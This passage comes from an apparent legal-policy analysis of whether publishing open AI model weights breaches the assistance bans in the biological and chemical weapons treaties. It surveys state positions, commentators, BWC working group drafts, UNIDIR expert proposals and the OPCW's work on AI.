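The opposing argument is that "assist" ordinarily means helping someone in particular, so a state that posts a model adds to public knowledge without joining anyone's project. States have published patents and opened archives for decades without treating this as assistance, and both treaties provide for wide exchange of science for peaceful purposes. The Bosnian Genocide judgment also makes it hard to hold a state responsible for the risk that some unknown user will do wrong.

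The United States has come closest to this position. It defended its weapons-related patents in 2022 and left published weights out of its export controls in 2025, but it did not say either time how the assistance ban applies to models. Australia's definition of assistance under the landmine treaty requires direct physical participation. No release of model weights would count as assistance under that definition, but Australia has not proposed using it for the biological and chemical weapons treaties.

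Some authors consider existing law inadequate but do not argue that it permits every release. Goldsmith, in *Establishing US-China cooperation on open-source AI-biosecurity risks*, writes that the BWC "does not adequately cover modern biosecurity risks". He mainly blames its lack of verification and funding, and he does not analyse Article III. He wants the United States and China to agree on norms for open biological models. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers calls for an international agreement on AI and biological weapons "disconnected from reality". If he is right, the existing bans matter more, because governments are unlikely to replace them with clearer ones.

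The argument for a complete exemption fails in the example of the waiting ally, because the state uses the public website to reach a particular recipient. The argument is much more persuasive for ordinary releases, because a general language model has millions of lawful users and its developer seldom knows of anyone who needs it for a weapon.

### What treaty meetings have said about open models

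The BWC working group has discussed AI without addressing open weights directly. When delegates debated science and technology in August 2025, some wanted the text to be "technology-agnostic" so it would not become outdated, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). The treaty has lasted partly because it does not list technologies. But text that avoids naming AI lets states disagree later about whether it covers the release of open weights.

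The chair's draft from that October, the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), follows this approach. Its section on science and technology refers to "emerging and converging technologies", encourages voluntary codes of conduct, and calls for states to develop national measures against "intentional misuse of biology", but does not mention AI, model weights or the assistance ban. SIPRI reports that procedural deadlock stopped the group from adopting a final report at the end of 2025.

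Experts who advised the parties made more specific proposals in *Panelists’ Recommendations* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Cassidy Nelson wanted states to count cloud computing and secure access to hosted models as peaceful assistance under Article X, arguing that this would spread the benefits of modern biology without the proliferation risks of "open-sourcing sensitive model weights". She also wanted codes of conduct for training and releasing biological models. Geoffrey Otim suggested a common framework with different levels of access according to risk, and help for poorer countries to use the safer tools.

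These are proposals from individuals, and adopting them would not make open release a breach of Article III. But Nelson's idea could make restrictions easier to defend, since a government that withheld the weights could offer access in another form. Countries that fear losing that access in a political dispute might prefer their own copy of the weights.

By August 2026 the delegates were mainly negotiating wording. CBW Events records no debate about open-weight models at that session, although the chair spoke about viruses designed with AI. Transfer controls remained "deeply contested", according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates agreed on part of a paragraph about transfer restrictions only after rewriting it to recall what earlier review conferences had said. They still had not settled the older argument about laboratory goods, so a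 new agreement on weights is unlikely in the near future.

The OPCW's advisory working group on AI listed "open-source synthesis tools" among the things people could use, deliberately or by accident, in ways that undermine the CWC. It proposed partnerships with AI developers, scientific publishers and journals to make them more aware of the treaty. Its plan to warn vendors and encourage safeguards may work for a company that hosts its own tool. But an open-source project may have no company behind it, and even a willing developer cannot add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.
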